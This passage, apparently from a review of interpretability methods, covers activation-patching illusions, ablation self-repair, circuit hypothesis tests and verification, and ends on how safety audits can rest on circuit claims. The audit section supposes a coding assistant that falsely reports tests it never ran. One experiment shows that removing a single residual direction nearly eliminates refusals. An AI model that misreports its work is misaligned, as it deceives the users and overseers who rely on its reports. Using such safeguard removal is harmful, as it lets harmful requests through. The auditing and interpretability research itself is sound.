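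The second neuron now outputs −1, a value it never takes on a real prompt, so the answer changes. Patching the first neuron alone has no effect, because nothing downstream depends on it. Patching the second alone replaces 0 with 0. Patching both neurons completely gives (−1, 0), which also leaves the answer unchanged. Only the diagonal patch changes the answer, because it turns a difference in the first neuron into a change in the second.

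### Names and facts

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in a real model, using the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the wrong name, mostly by signalling whether it came first or second. The MLP block of layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes very little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for name order in that block, and another in the residual stream just after it. They then patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names, so a successful patch would make the model predict the wrong name.

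| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction of 100% means the model no longer prefers either name on average. The MLP block has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space can't affect anything later in the model. Most of the MLP direction's effect depends on its part in those dimensions. Patching the whole block instead makes the model slightly more confident of the right name. For the stream, Makelov and colleagues treated whatever the three name movers can't read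 as disconnected, and removing that part made little difference.

The test prompts used names, objects, places and templates that DAS hadn't trained on, so memorised prompts don't explain the result. The restriction to a single direction doesn't explain it either. With 100 directions in the MLP block, the reduction was 62%, and patching the disconnected and connected parts separately lowered it to 17%.

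Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction on the activations of an MLP block with random weights. They patched along this direction and added the resulting change to the real block's output, which reduced the logit difference even more than the original MLP direction had. The effect seems to depend on the block's position between two groups of heads that communicate, since a random block can't have learned anything about names. They therefore expect similar directions in any MLP block that a signal bypasses through the residual stream.

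The patch shows that the name movers can respond to a signal about name order even when it comes from an unusual place, but it is poor evidence that the MLP block normally supplies that signal. Removing the disconnected part of the direction exposes the problem, as does patching the whole component. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, where a signal can't bypass the patch.

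The same pattern appeared for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching along a trained direction often made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with the location of a different landmark. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated the effect, and patching the whole MLP block did almost nothing.

This may explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME could edit a fact in layers that didn't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35, a ROME edit closely resembles an intervention along one direction. Without its disconnected part, that intervention had almost no effect, with every rewrite score below 0.001. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant path. This doesn't matter if the goal is only to change the model, but it means a successful edit doesn't show where the fact was stored.

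### Whether "illusion" is the right word

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Several of them developed DAS, and they think these directions show how networks spread information over many neurons.

Their main technical argument uses a toy network from the original paper. An input x produces three activations, (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The third neuron carries the signal. Patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output to 5. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0) has the same effect, because it changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

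Wu and colleagues applied the disconnected-part check to the third neuron, which Makelov and colleagues consider the right answer. The output depends only on the combination (0, 2, 1), so most of the third neuron's direction counts as disconnected. They calculate that without that part, the patch moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the check rejects a good explanation.

The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remaining direction at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues patch along directions of length 1, and rescaling to that length brings the output to the full 5. A footnote in the reply says that rescaling would make the loss larger, but it makes the loss smaller. Rescaling doesn't fix the check, though, because the connected part of (1, 1, 0) also lies along (0, 2, 1), so the illusory direction produces the full 5 as well. The check can't distinguish a good direction from a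 bad one in this network because the output is a single number. It is more informative for an MLP block that writes 768 numbers.

The two teams also read the IOI figures differently. Wu and colleagues focus on the 4.2% of answers that changed, which they consider a failure to find any relevant structure. They note that a large percentage reduction in logit difference can mean very little. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference falls by about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in the original paper that a patch can matter even if it changes few answers. Four heads normally write the name-order signal, so they considered removing nearly half of the model's preference a large effect for a single component. The average logit difference in their test data is about 3.3, so the reduction changes the probability by more than a fraction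 of a percentage point.

The reply makes a stronger case about the experiments on facts. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that always produces the donor's answer would pass this test, regardless of what the model knows about landmarks. Wu and colleagues recommend training each direction on many facts and testing it on others.

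The experimental results are hardly in dispute. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search, they got the intended answer about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block. They agreed that the block carries almost no information about name order. They also found that the signal emerges mainly from the attention heads of layer 8, as Wang and colleagues had reported, though no single head was enough.

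The disagreement is about what counts as a part of the network. In the two-neuron example, someone could say that the layer contains two name-order signals, along (1, 1) and (1, −1), which normally cancel out. The diagonal patch would then disturb one of two real signals. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this reading and show that rotating the axes of the toy network puts the illusory direction in the third neuron's place. Calling the direction an illusion requires treating the boundaries of components such as MLP blocks as real. Makelov and colleagues defend this because heads and MLP blocks do different kinds of work, and they think strong signals that exactly cancel are unlikely to be common.

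The random-weights experiment favours them. Cancelling signals may well exist in the MLP block in a mathematical sense, but if an untrained block has them too, we can infer little from them about what the model learned.

### Simplified models and replacement models

An explanation can also be a simpler model that researchers run in place of the original. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested how well such models predict the original's behavior on unfamiliar inputs in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained small transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to 10 deep. To choose the next closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket still open, and an attention head in the second layer does this.

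The head computes where to attend by comparing a list of numbers for the current position with a list for each earlier one. Friedman and colleagues kept only the directions in which these lists varied most over 1,000 training sequences. Four directions were enough to reproduce almost all of the original's predictions on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, which the original handled almost perfectly, the simplified model's predictions were often different. It seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, and lost the finer detail the original needs in harder cases.

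Another simplification made the head attend only to its highest-scoring position. The simplified model matched the original model on new patterns but did slightly better on brackets nested more deeply than in training. A simplified model can therefore make the original look either worse or better at generalising than it is. The original IOI circuit made its model look better than it is on prompts that mention Mary two or three times.

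Friedman and colleagues got similar results with models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java and tested them on Java, JavaScript, PHP and Go. The largest gaps were on words that had appeared earlier in the function. Simplifying one head cut agreement with the original model on these words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the unfamiliar languages. But there was no clear gap on Java functions with deeper nesting, so not every change of input has this effect.

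In these experiments, the simplified model appears to match the original because the inputs were chosen narrowly. Researchers can check for this by running both models on inputs that differ systematically from the ones used to build the simplification. They should compare the two models' answers with each other, not just with the correct answers, because a simplified model that does better than the original is also a poor description of it.

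Attribution graphs, a more recent way of tracing circuits, raise the same issue. Researchers build a replacement model, in which transcoders replace the MLP blocks, and trace how the transcoder features influence one another and the output on a particular prompt. Transcoders only approximate the blocks, so researchers usually add error terms to correct for the difference, and they hold the attention weights at their original values.

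The error terms guarantee that the replacement model's output matches the original model's on the prompt under study. Suppose an MLP block contributes 5 to the right answer and the transcoder's features account for 3. An error term of 2 makes the total exact, but an error term of 9 would do the same if the features accounted for −4, so the match isn't evidence that the features are right. If a researcher halves the features that account for 3, the replacement model predicts a contribution of 1.5 + 2 = 3.5. The researcher can test this prediction by making the corresponding change in the original model.

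Even a transcoder with very small errors can misdescribe the original model's steps. In the earlier test on known Boolean logic, transcoders matched the outputs but skipped intermediate steps, so a graph built from them would show shortcuts that the original model doesn't have. Changing an intermediate step in the original model should expose this, because the output will change where the graph predicts no effect. Readable features don't rule out the problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that sparse autoencoders find apparently interpretable features even in transformers with random weights.

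### Repair after ablation

The illusions so far make a component or an explanation look better than it is, but ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer in a language model recalling facts, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so gives a network a reason to develop backups. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the most likely token.

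What an ablation measures is the component's own contribution minus whatever the rest of the network makes up:

measured effect = direct contribution − compensation

Suppose a head adds 3 to a margin of 5. When researchers ablate it, a backup head that had been adding nothing starts to add 2. The margin falls from 5 to 4, so the measured effect is 1, a third of what the head contributes in an ordinary run. This kind of compensation is why Wang and colleagues saw the logit difference drop by just 5% after ablating all the name movers.

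Compensation can happen without a backup. Suppose some heads add 4 to the margin, a suppressing head subtracts half of whatever they add, and the rest of the network adds 3. The margin is 4 − 2 + 3 = 5. Ablating the first group of heads leaves the suppressing head with nothing to subtract, so the margin falls to 3. The measured effect is 2, although the ablated heads added 4.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair is of this sort. It treats an ablation as a dose whose size depends on the replacement value, so zero and mean ablation can give the same component very different doses. On IOI, it identified seven heads whose responses follow its proposed law, and all seven were counterweights that already opposed the answer in the intact model. It also cites Rushing and Nanda, who attribute part of self-repair to transformers' rescaling of the residual stream.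 If removing a head shrinks the stream from a size of 10 to 8, restoring the standard size makes every remaining contribution 25% larger.

Pythia-410M seems to have both backups and counterweights. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing ten heads that retrieve earlier text, one at a time. As more were removed, backup heads contributed more and copy suppression weakened, almost vanishing by the tenth removal.

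A second experiment separated the two responses. It left the retrieval heads running but removed their direct contribution from the inputs of selected later heads. The suppressing heads suppressed less, as expected if they respond to the retrieval heads' output. The backup heads hardly changed, so losing that direct input can't be what activates them after a full ablation.

Backup heads do little while the model's main heads are working, so their response to ablation shows a capacity the model doesn't normally use. Counterweights already push against the answer in the intact model, and ablation only makes them easier to notice. Researchers can therefore tell the two apart by measuring each head's contribution before ablating anything. Comparing a component's direct contribution with the measured effect of ablating it shows how much the rest of the model compensated.

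Finding backup heads requires ablating heads jointly. The method in *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures how much more a head matters once the main heads are ablated, which is why it found the known backup heads in GPT-2 small much more reliably than ablating heads one at a time.

### Alignment maps that do the computing

DAS uses a linear map to match an algorithm's variables to a network's activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be nonlinear, then under certain assumptions any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the same task.

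The proof relies mainly on two assumptions: each layer's activations still identify the exact input, and some activation at each layer can produce any given output. Suppose four prompts give activations of 0.13, 0.58, 0.71 and 0.94 at some layer. A flexible enough map can match each number to the value that the algorithm's variable would have on that prompt. After a researcher swaps in a value from another prompt, the inverse map can return an activation that makes the network output the answer the algorithm requires. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and produce the required output from the activation it receives.

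Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel, and the network gives its usual answer. This is why the theorem assumes that the network can do the task. In experiments, Sutter and colleagues found that maps could fit algorithms even to networks that can't do the task.

They tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on IOI. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the person giving something was named first or second. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy was 100% for untrained models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map was almost perfectly accurate throughout training. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance.

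Non-linear maps also erased differences between layers that linear maps had shown. In a small network that compares two pairs of inputs, a linear map fitted the proposed algorithm much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to indicate where the network stores its intermediate results. A non-linear map fitted almost perfectly in every layer. However, for an algorithm that copies the first input and then computes the answer in one step, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because the trained maps were still not powerful enough.

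In the untrained models, the evaluation setup produces the result. Testing on new examples doesn't always reveal this, because some of the learned maps also worked on unseen test data. On IOI, accuracy was low when the training and test prompts shared no names, so this stricter test did reveal the problem.

That check would miss the illusion in the MLP block of GPT-2 small, because Makelov and colleagues' direction also worked on new names. Their direction is linear, so requiring a linear map isn't a complete safeguard either. Sutter and colleagues report that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even linear maps can learn some of the task themselves. They know of no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be and suggest choosing case by case, based on how the model probably encodes the feature.

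### Working circuits from random weights

A search that only deletes connections can also build a computation. Suppose a task needs a connection with a weight of 0.70, and a random network offers five parallel connections with weights of 0.93, −0.41, 0.18, −0.76 and 0.52. Keeping the first three and deleting the others gives exactly 0.70. Twenty random weights have more than a million subsets, so some subset will usually come very close to any moderate target. Given enough random weights, a mask can therefore produce a network that does a task nobody trained it to do, because the choice of which weights to delete contains the information about the task.

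A circuit search has less freedom than this because it normally deletes whole edges or components. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges in the usual graph but about 124 million weights. Even so, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes circuit discovery among the methods that can return plausible explanations of random networks. The earlier pruning experiment, which produced an accurate circuit for a nonsense task, suggests that something similar happens in trained networks.

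The parts of such a circuit exist in the original model, and the network can do the task with everything else turned off. But the search put those parts together, so the ability belongs more to the pruned network than to the original. Running the same search on a network with random weights, or on a task the model can't have learned, shows how good a circuit the search can build by itself. The comparison has to include size as well as score, because the circuit for the nonsense task differed noticeably from the one for a real task only in being about three times as large.

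## Tests that would support a claim about a circuit

A faithfulness score is hard to interpret on its own. A random circuit of the same size might score as well, a new sample of prompts might give a different circuit, and the circuit might no longer match the model on inputs just outside the sample. Since 2024, researchers have developed tests for each of these problems, some with mathematical guarantees.

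### Hypothesis tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned faithfulness, completeness and minimality into statistical tests. Each test has a null hypothesis that describes an ideal circuit. The researcher rejects this hypothesis if the data would be very unlikely were it true; otherwise, the circuit passes.

- Equivalence is the test of faithfulness. Its null hypothesis is that on a random prompt, the circuit has between a 40% and a 60% chance of scoring higher than the full model.
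- Independence is the test of completeness. Its null hypothesis is that after ablation of the circuit, the score of what remains is statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
- Minimality concerns one edge at a time. Its null hypothesis is that removing the edge changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge would, at least 90% of the time. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit.

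They tested six published circuits. Two came from models compiled with Tracr, so their correct circuits were known.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a string (compiled) | passed | passed | passed |
| Proportion of "x" (compiled) | passed | passed | passed |
| Induction | failed | passed | passed |
| Docstring | failed | failed | passed |
| Later year | failed | failed | failed |
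| IOI | failed | failed | failed |

The compiled circuits passed every test, which suggests that the tests can identify a correct circuit. The two circuits from GPT-2 small failed every test, and Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the later-year circuit's edges and about 20% of the IOI circuit's without making either less faithful.

A pass is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a circuit can also pass when there is too little data. On 20 prompts, a circuit that scored below the full model on 14 would pass the equivalence test, since a circuit right at the 60% limit would score lower on 14 or more about a quarter of the time. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often their tests miss a bad circuit. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half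 can pass. A circuit could also pass the independence test even if the rest of the network still did the task, because if the rest got the same high score on every prompt, its score would be unrelated to the full model's.

A circuit that fails a test can still have value. The IOI and later-year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. Ablating any of the four circuits from trained models also did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size from outside the circuit. But the damage from ablation can be misleading. When Shi and colleagues took the replacement values from corrupted prompts, ablating the IOI circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model, which didn't happen with zero ablation.

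### Null models

A researcher can also compare the network with other networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the complete analysis on the real network and then on several null models, which lack the mechanism in question. If B is the number of null models, the p-value is:

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

If the real network were no different from the B null models, each of the B + 1 networks would be equally likely to get the top score, so the real one would come first with probability 1/(B + 1). With 20 null models, that is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual cutoff of 0.05. The test is valid for any B, but when B is this small, a single null model that matches the real network's score raises p above the cutoff, to 2/21, or 0.095.

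Null models differ in what they test. Randomising all the weights shows whether the result depends on training, while randomising one block shows whether it depends on what that block learned. Makelov and colleagues did something similar with the MLP block in GPT-2 small. Rotating the residual stream at random keeps the distances between activations but scrambles the directions that later components read. Testing partly trained versions of the model shows whether the result appears before the model has learned the task.

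The experiments in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* test probes rather than circuits. Probes are classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT identified the sentiment of film reviews much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly outperformed those on the random copies. Random guessing was too easy a comparison because much of the information is already in the words and survives a pass through random layers.

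Applying this test to circuits takes more work, since the search has to run again on every null model. A null model with random weights has almost no logit difference on IOI prompts, so the denominator of a faithfulness ratio would be close to zero. Scoring circuits by task accuracy avoids this problem.

Beating the null models shows that the result depends on training, but several different circuits could beat them. For the earlier network where A and B each copy the input, the paper recommends reporting that either pathway is enough on ordinary inputs. Nobody can list every passing circuit in a language model, but researchers can repeat the search and report which edges always appear, as Chen and colleagues did for IOI.

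The paper's other reporting steps are to state the task, including the queries and the error measure, and how much error the best explanation leaves. Researchers should also report how much the explanation varies between samples and random seeds, and which alternatives they haven't ruled out. Most of this takes little compute, because resampling the prompts can reuse stored activations. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

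### Stability when the examples change

Circuits found on slightly different datasets often differ. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee against this that works with any discovery method:

1. Make 1,000 reduced copies of the dataset, deleting each example from each copy with a fixed probability p.
2. Run the discovery method on every copy.
3. Put a component in the circuit if more than a share t of the runs include it, and leave it out if more than t exclude it. Otherwise, classify it as undecided and leave it out of the certified circuit.

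In practice, the method allows for sampling error in these shares, so that the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

For images, Anani and colleagues mostly used p = 0.6 and t = 0.95. Suppose someone replaces one example in the dataset. In 60% of runs, step 1 deletes that example anyway, so the replacement can affect at most 40% of runs. A component that was in 95% of runs is therefore still in at least 55%, which is a majority. With r changes, all the changed examples disappear together in a share p^r of runs, so the majority is safe as long as:

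t − (1 − p^r) ≥ 0.5, or r ≤ log(1.5 − t) / log p

The default settings give 1.17, which rounds down to one example added, removed or replaced. Deleting 99% of the examples in each run raises the figure to 59, but leaves the discovery method only 1% of the data.

The formula guarantees only that a majority of runs will still agree, which is weaker than the paper's claim that the certified circuit stays unchanged. Suppose the discovery method includes a component whenever the data contain at least one of six particular examples. This happens in 1 − 0.6^6 = 95.3% of runs, so the component goes into the circuit. Removing one of the six examples lowers the share to 1 − 0.6^5 = 92.2%, so the component becomes undecided and drops out. The formula does rule out a component switching from a certified "in" to a certified "out".

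The procedure takes only about 2.4 times as long as a single run because the 1,000 runs can share stored computations. It also produces smaller circuits. For IOI in GPT-2 small, ordinary EAP-IG needed 30% of the edges for perfect accuracy, and the certified version 13%. For the later-year task, the figures were 4% and 1%.

The results for images are harder to interpret. On a set of difficult photographs, the full vision model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. Anani and colleagues conclude that the circuits capture the concepts well, but such a large gap also means they don't reproduce the model's behaviour. Part of the gap may arise because each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" for every image would score 100%.

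A circuit can also be stable without being correct. A discovery method that returned the same 26 random heads for every dataset would pass this test. The guarantee covers only measurement error from the choice of examples, with the ablation, metric and discovery method held fixed.

### Proofs over ranges of inputs and replacement values

The tests so far use a finite sample of inputs. Formal verification can prove that a circuit matches its network on every input in a continuous range. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other for every input in the range.

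Circuits found this way were compared with circuits found by checking sampled inputs, using small image classifiers. A circuit was "robust" if it stayed within the tolerance throughout the range.

| Images | Robust, sampled | Robust, verified | Units, sampled | Units, verified | Minutes, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 |
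| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 |
| Runway views (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 |

The verified circuits are only slightly larger, but the sampled ones took under a second to find. The 100% figures follow from the search method, which kept only circuits that the verifier could certify. The low figures for the sampled circuits are more informative because they show how often a circuit that passes on a sample fails on nearby inputs.

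Hadad and colleagues also verified circuits over ranges of replacement values instead of using zero or the mean. They required the circuit to match the network whenever the ablated components took values that the network produces on some input in the range. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation met this standard between 33% and 63% of the time.

This test still involves a choice about which replacement values to allow. In the toy model of "is" and "are", k outputs 1 on every input, so 1 is the only replacement value the test allows for it. The circuit of u and v therefore passes without k, as it does under resample ablation. It passes because the test excludes zero, and a researcher who wants to know whether the model needs k's constant output would have to allow zero.

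Proofs also require an exact definition of "minimal". Hadad and colleagues give an example with two binary inputs, x1 and x2, and six components. The network combines the components with XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1:

v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2, v6 = 0

The duplicates cancel, so the output is x2. The circuit {v1, v2, v3} also outputs x2, and removing any one component breaks it, but removing v2 and v3 together leaves the output unchanged. The circuit {v2, v4} has no removable part, but it is twice the size of the smallest circuit, {v1}.

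Hadad and colleagues prove that deleting components one at a time leads to a circuit with no removable part, as long as adding components never makes a passing circuit fail. They also show how to choose the ranges so that this condition holds. Ordinary faithfulness scores don't necessarily meet it. When Shi and colleagues removed edges from the IOI circuit, its faithfulness rose at some points and fell at others.

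Language models are much harder to verify. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) directly verified circuits in a transformer with about 8,000 parameters that chooses closing quotation marks and brackets, with only 128 possible inputs per task. At the scale of GPT-2 small, Somani first had to rebuild the model by replacing the attention and neuron functions with simpler ones, removing the steps that rescale the residual stream, and replacing the circuit's attention heads with short programs. A solver proved that the final three-edge quotation-mark circuit chooses the right mark on all 1,280 listed prompts and that each edge is necessary for at least one of them under zero ablation.

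Somani states that this result concerns the rebuilt model. The earlier failures may be more informative about ordinary models. Small circuits extracted from the GPT-2-sized model were repeatedly almost exact, but made mistakes outside the data used to extract them. For brackets, the only exact circuit kept all 144 attention heads. Requiring perfect agreement may therefore produce a circuit too large to explain much.

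Even where a proof is feasible, it doesn't identify the mechanism. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out that proof-based methods certify how a model or circuit behaves without establishing that the circuit is the only correct one. Somani likewise doesn't claim that the model has no other way to reach the same answer.

### How many trials a claim needs

He and colleagues, who compared the IOI circuits of six GPT-2 models, also worked out when a finite experiment can establish a claim about a mechanism. The answer depends on how well the experiment can distinguish the real mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false. They call this the information distance, D. It is the average evidence per trial in favour of the real mechanism over that rival, when the researcher divides the trials among the available experiments in the best way:

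D = max over divisions of the trials, of the min over rivals, of the average KL(real outcomes, rival outcomes)

KL is the same divergence that ACDC uses to compare outputs.

If D is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. For example, ordinary inputs alone can't show that the earlier network uses both A and B, so D is zero for that claim until the experiment includes interventions.

If D is above zero, a procedure that is certain to establish the claim eventually, and that would assert a false claim with probability at most α, needs on average at least this many trials:

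log(1/α) / D

The logarithm is natural. With α = 0.05 and D = 0.01, this is 3.0 / 0.01, or about 300 trials.

A D of about 0.01 is realistic for circuits. Suppose the claim is that swapping a particular set of heads changes the answer more than 90% of the time, and the true rate is 94%. The closest rate that would make the claim false is 90%, and the divergence between the two is about 0.01. If the true rate were 91%, D would be about 0.0006 and the minimum would be about 5,200 trials. The minimum grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the true rate and 90%, so claims that are only just true take a very large number of trials to establish. He and colleagues' procedure took between 3.5 and 19 times the theoretical minimum.

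Researchers usually test many sets of heads on one batch of prompts and report any that clear the threshold. This favours sets that happened to score well on that batch. In simulations by He and colleagues, where the claims were false by half a percentage point, this method accepted them 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. Their own procedure accepted no false claims in 3,600 attempts.

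They then tried it on seven chat models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, using IOI, recalling capital cities and answering multiple-choice questions as tasks. For each model and task, they searched for small sets of heads that could change the answer and estimated each set's success rate in a pilot. Before the main experiment, they registered claims of the form "at most k heads are enough at this threshold", with the predicted number of trials. Each trial then used a new pair of prompts.

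He and colleagues certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested, using between 32 and about 45,000 trials for each. For 89% of these, the number of trials fell within the predicted range. This is strong evidence that researchers can plan how many trials such experiments need. The certification rate is not an estimate of how often circuit claims are true, because they registered only claims that the pilot had supported and tested only those for which they could run enough trials.

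The 5% error rate also applies to each claim separately, so 223 claims would produce about 11 false certificates on average in the worst case. The real number is probably much lower, because every certified set also cleared its threshold on a separate sample.

A claim that no smaller set of heads is enough needs far more testing, because the researcher has to rule out every smaller set. Ruling out all single heads took about 1,000 trials per model, and all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. He and colleagues established the exact circuit size in six of the 16 combinations of model and task. On the capital-cities task, the circuit had two heads in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and three in both the smaller and the larger model from the same family.

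They also tested whether refusals of harmful requests depend on a single direction in the residual stream. In five models, 120 to 200 trials were enough to certify that, with some direction removed, the model doesn't refuse more than 90% of harmful requests. Refusal rates fell from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. A response counted as a refusal if its first 12 tokens contained a typical refusal phrase.

A certificate for a set of heads shows only that some set of at most k heads can carry the answer at the last position. Other sets may do so as well, and the certificate doesn't show how the heads work.

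### What a complete circuit claim would state

With enough trials, a researcher could certify that k belongs to the smallest perfect circuit in the toy model under zero ablation, and also that it doesn't under resample ablation. Both results would be correct, so more trials wouldn't bring them into agreement. Tests like these reduce the chance of error under a given ablation method, but the researcher still has to choose the method.

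A complete claim would therefore include:

- the exact model, and the components and connections in the circuit
- the range of inputs, and how the researchers sampled them
- the replacement values, their source and the token positions
- the metric, how the researchers averaged it and the pass threshold
- whether the claim is that this circuit passes, that some circuit of this size passes, that no smaller one does or that no other one does
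- the search method, and any other circuits that passed
- the results of the same analysis on random circuits and null models
- the error rate, and which sources of error it covers

In earlier work on GPT-2 small, He and colleagues found that swapping three heads is enough to change the answer. Their result comes close to this standard because they specified the prompts (12 templates and 149 names), the swap, the token position and the threshold, and showed that no smaller set of heads passes.

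This is much more informative than "three heads in GPT-2 small identify the indirect object". The main omission is a null model, such as an early training checkpoint, which would show how well the same search does before the network has learned the task.

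## What a safety audit can rest on a circuit claim

A safety audit examines whether an AI system is safe enough for a particular use, ideally with help from people independent of its developer. Behavioural tests show what a model did on the test inputs. Auditors hope that evidence from inside the model will also show why it did that and what it would do on other inputs.

Suppose a coding assistant sometimes reports that its tests passed when it never ran them, and researchers have found a circuit that seems to produce these false reports. An auditor might want to establish any of four claims:

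- The circuit produces the false reports in a given set of coding sessions.
- Nothing else in the model produces them.
- The model contains no mechanism for deceiving users.
- The finding will still hold after the developer trains the model further.

### Explaining a known behaviour

The claim about a given set of sessions is the easiest to support. The auditor can swap activations between sessions with false reports and sessions with honest ones, and check that the report changes as predicted on fresh sessions. The auditor should also run the same analysis on random circuits and null models.

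The test has to use the weights as deployed, including any rounding the company does to save memory, and sessions with the same system prompts, tools and lengths as real ones. The metric has to measure the behaviour the auditor cares about. The refusal test by He and colleagues checked only how responses began, so an auditor who wants to know whether a model helped with a harmful request would have to judge the whole response.

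The auditor has to choose replacement values based on the question being investigated, because companies don't normally ablate parts of the models they sell, so deployment offers no guide. Using activations from honest sessions tests what makes a report false instead of honest, while using zeros also removes whatever the model needs to write any report at all. If the developer plans to fix the problem by switching the circuit off, however, the auditor should test exactly the ablated version that users will get.

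### What 3,000 matching prompts establish

Suppose the auditor draws 3,000 requests at random from deployment, and the circuit gives the same answer as the full model on all of them. If the two disagree on a share p of all requests, the chance of 3,000 matches in a row is (1 − p)^3000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The circuit could therefore still misdescribe the model's behaviour on 1 request in 1,000, or about 1,000 requests a day if the model receives a million. The model's behaviour on those requests may be harmless or harmful, and an auditor can't tell which from the circuit.

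| Result | 95% upper bound | Failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 of 3,000 match | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 2,999 of 3,000 match | 0.16% | 1,600 |
| 3,000 of 3,000 match, best of 20 circuits | 0.20% | 2,000 |
| 3 million of 3 million match | 0.0001% | 1 |

The bound doubles for the best of 20 circuits because each of them had a chance to match by luck.

All these figures assume that future requests resemble past ones. Suppose 0.1% of current requests start long sessions in which the assistant works alone, and the circuit is wrong about half of those and right about everything else. A sample of 3,000 requests would contain no failures about 22% of the time. If such requests later grew to 10% of the total, the circuit would be wrong 50,000 times a day. The bound also doesn't apply to an adversary, who can look for a failing input and send it repeatedly. The searches for worst cases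 in published circuits found failing inputs even where average scores were good.

An auditor could get the same statistical bound without a circuit by measuring the harm directly. If 3,000 random sessions contain no false reports, the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. A circuit is worth the extra work only if it helps predict behaviour on inputs outside the sample, as the circuit for closing nested lists did. An auditor could ask for similar predictions about unusual sessions and test them.

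### Ruling out other causes

To show that only the circuit produces the false reports, the auditor would ablate it and check that the reports stop. The test sessions have to cover every kind of situation in which the assistant might make a false report, including kinds not used to find the circuit.

If ablating the circuit reduces false reports from 40 in 1,000 sessions to two, something outside the circuit can still produce them. It may have been doing so already, or it may be a backup that became active only after the ablation. Measuring contributions in a run without the ablation helps distinguish these cases.

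False reports may also fall to zero because ablating the circuit has left the assistant unable to write any reports, so the auditor has to check that honest reports survive. This is a serious concern for circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks, since ablating one task's circuit often damages other tasks just as much. Even if honest reports survive, the result covers only the sessions tested. Tests on websites would not reveal a separate mechanism that produces false reports in, say, database work.

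### Claims of absence

The claim that a model contains no mechanism for deceiving users is the hardest to support. One confirmed example shows that such a mechanism exists, but ruling it out requires searching the whole model, under every condition in which the mechanism might act, with a method that would detect it.

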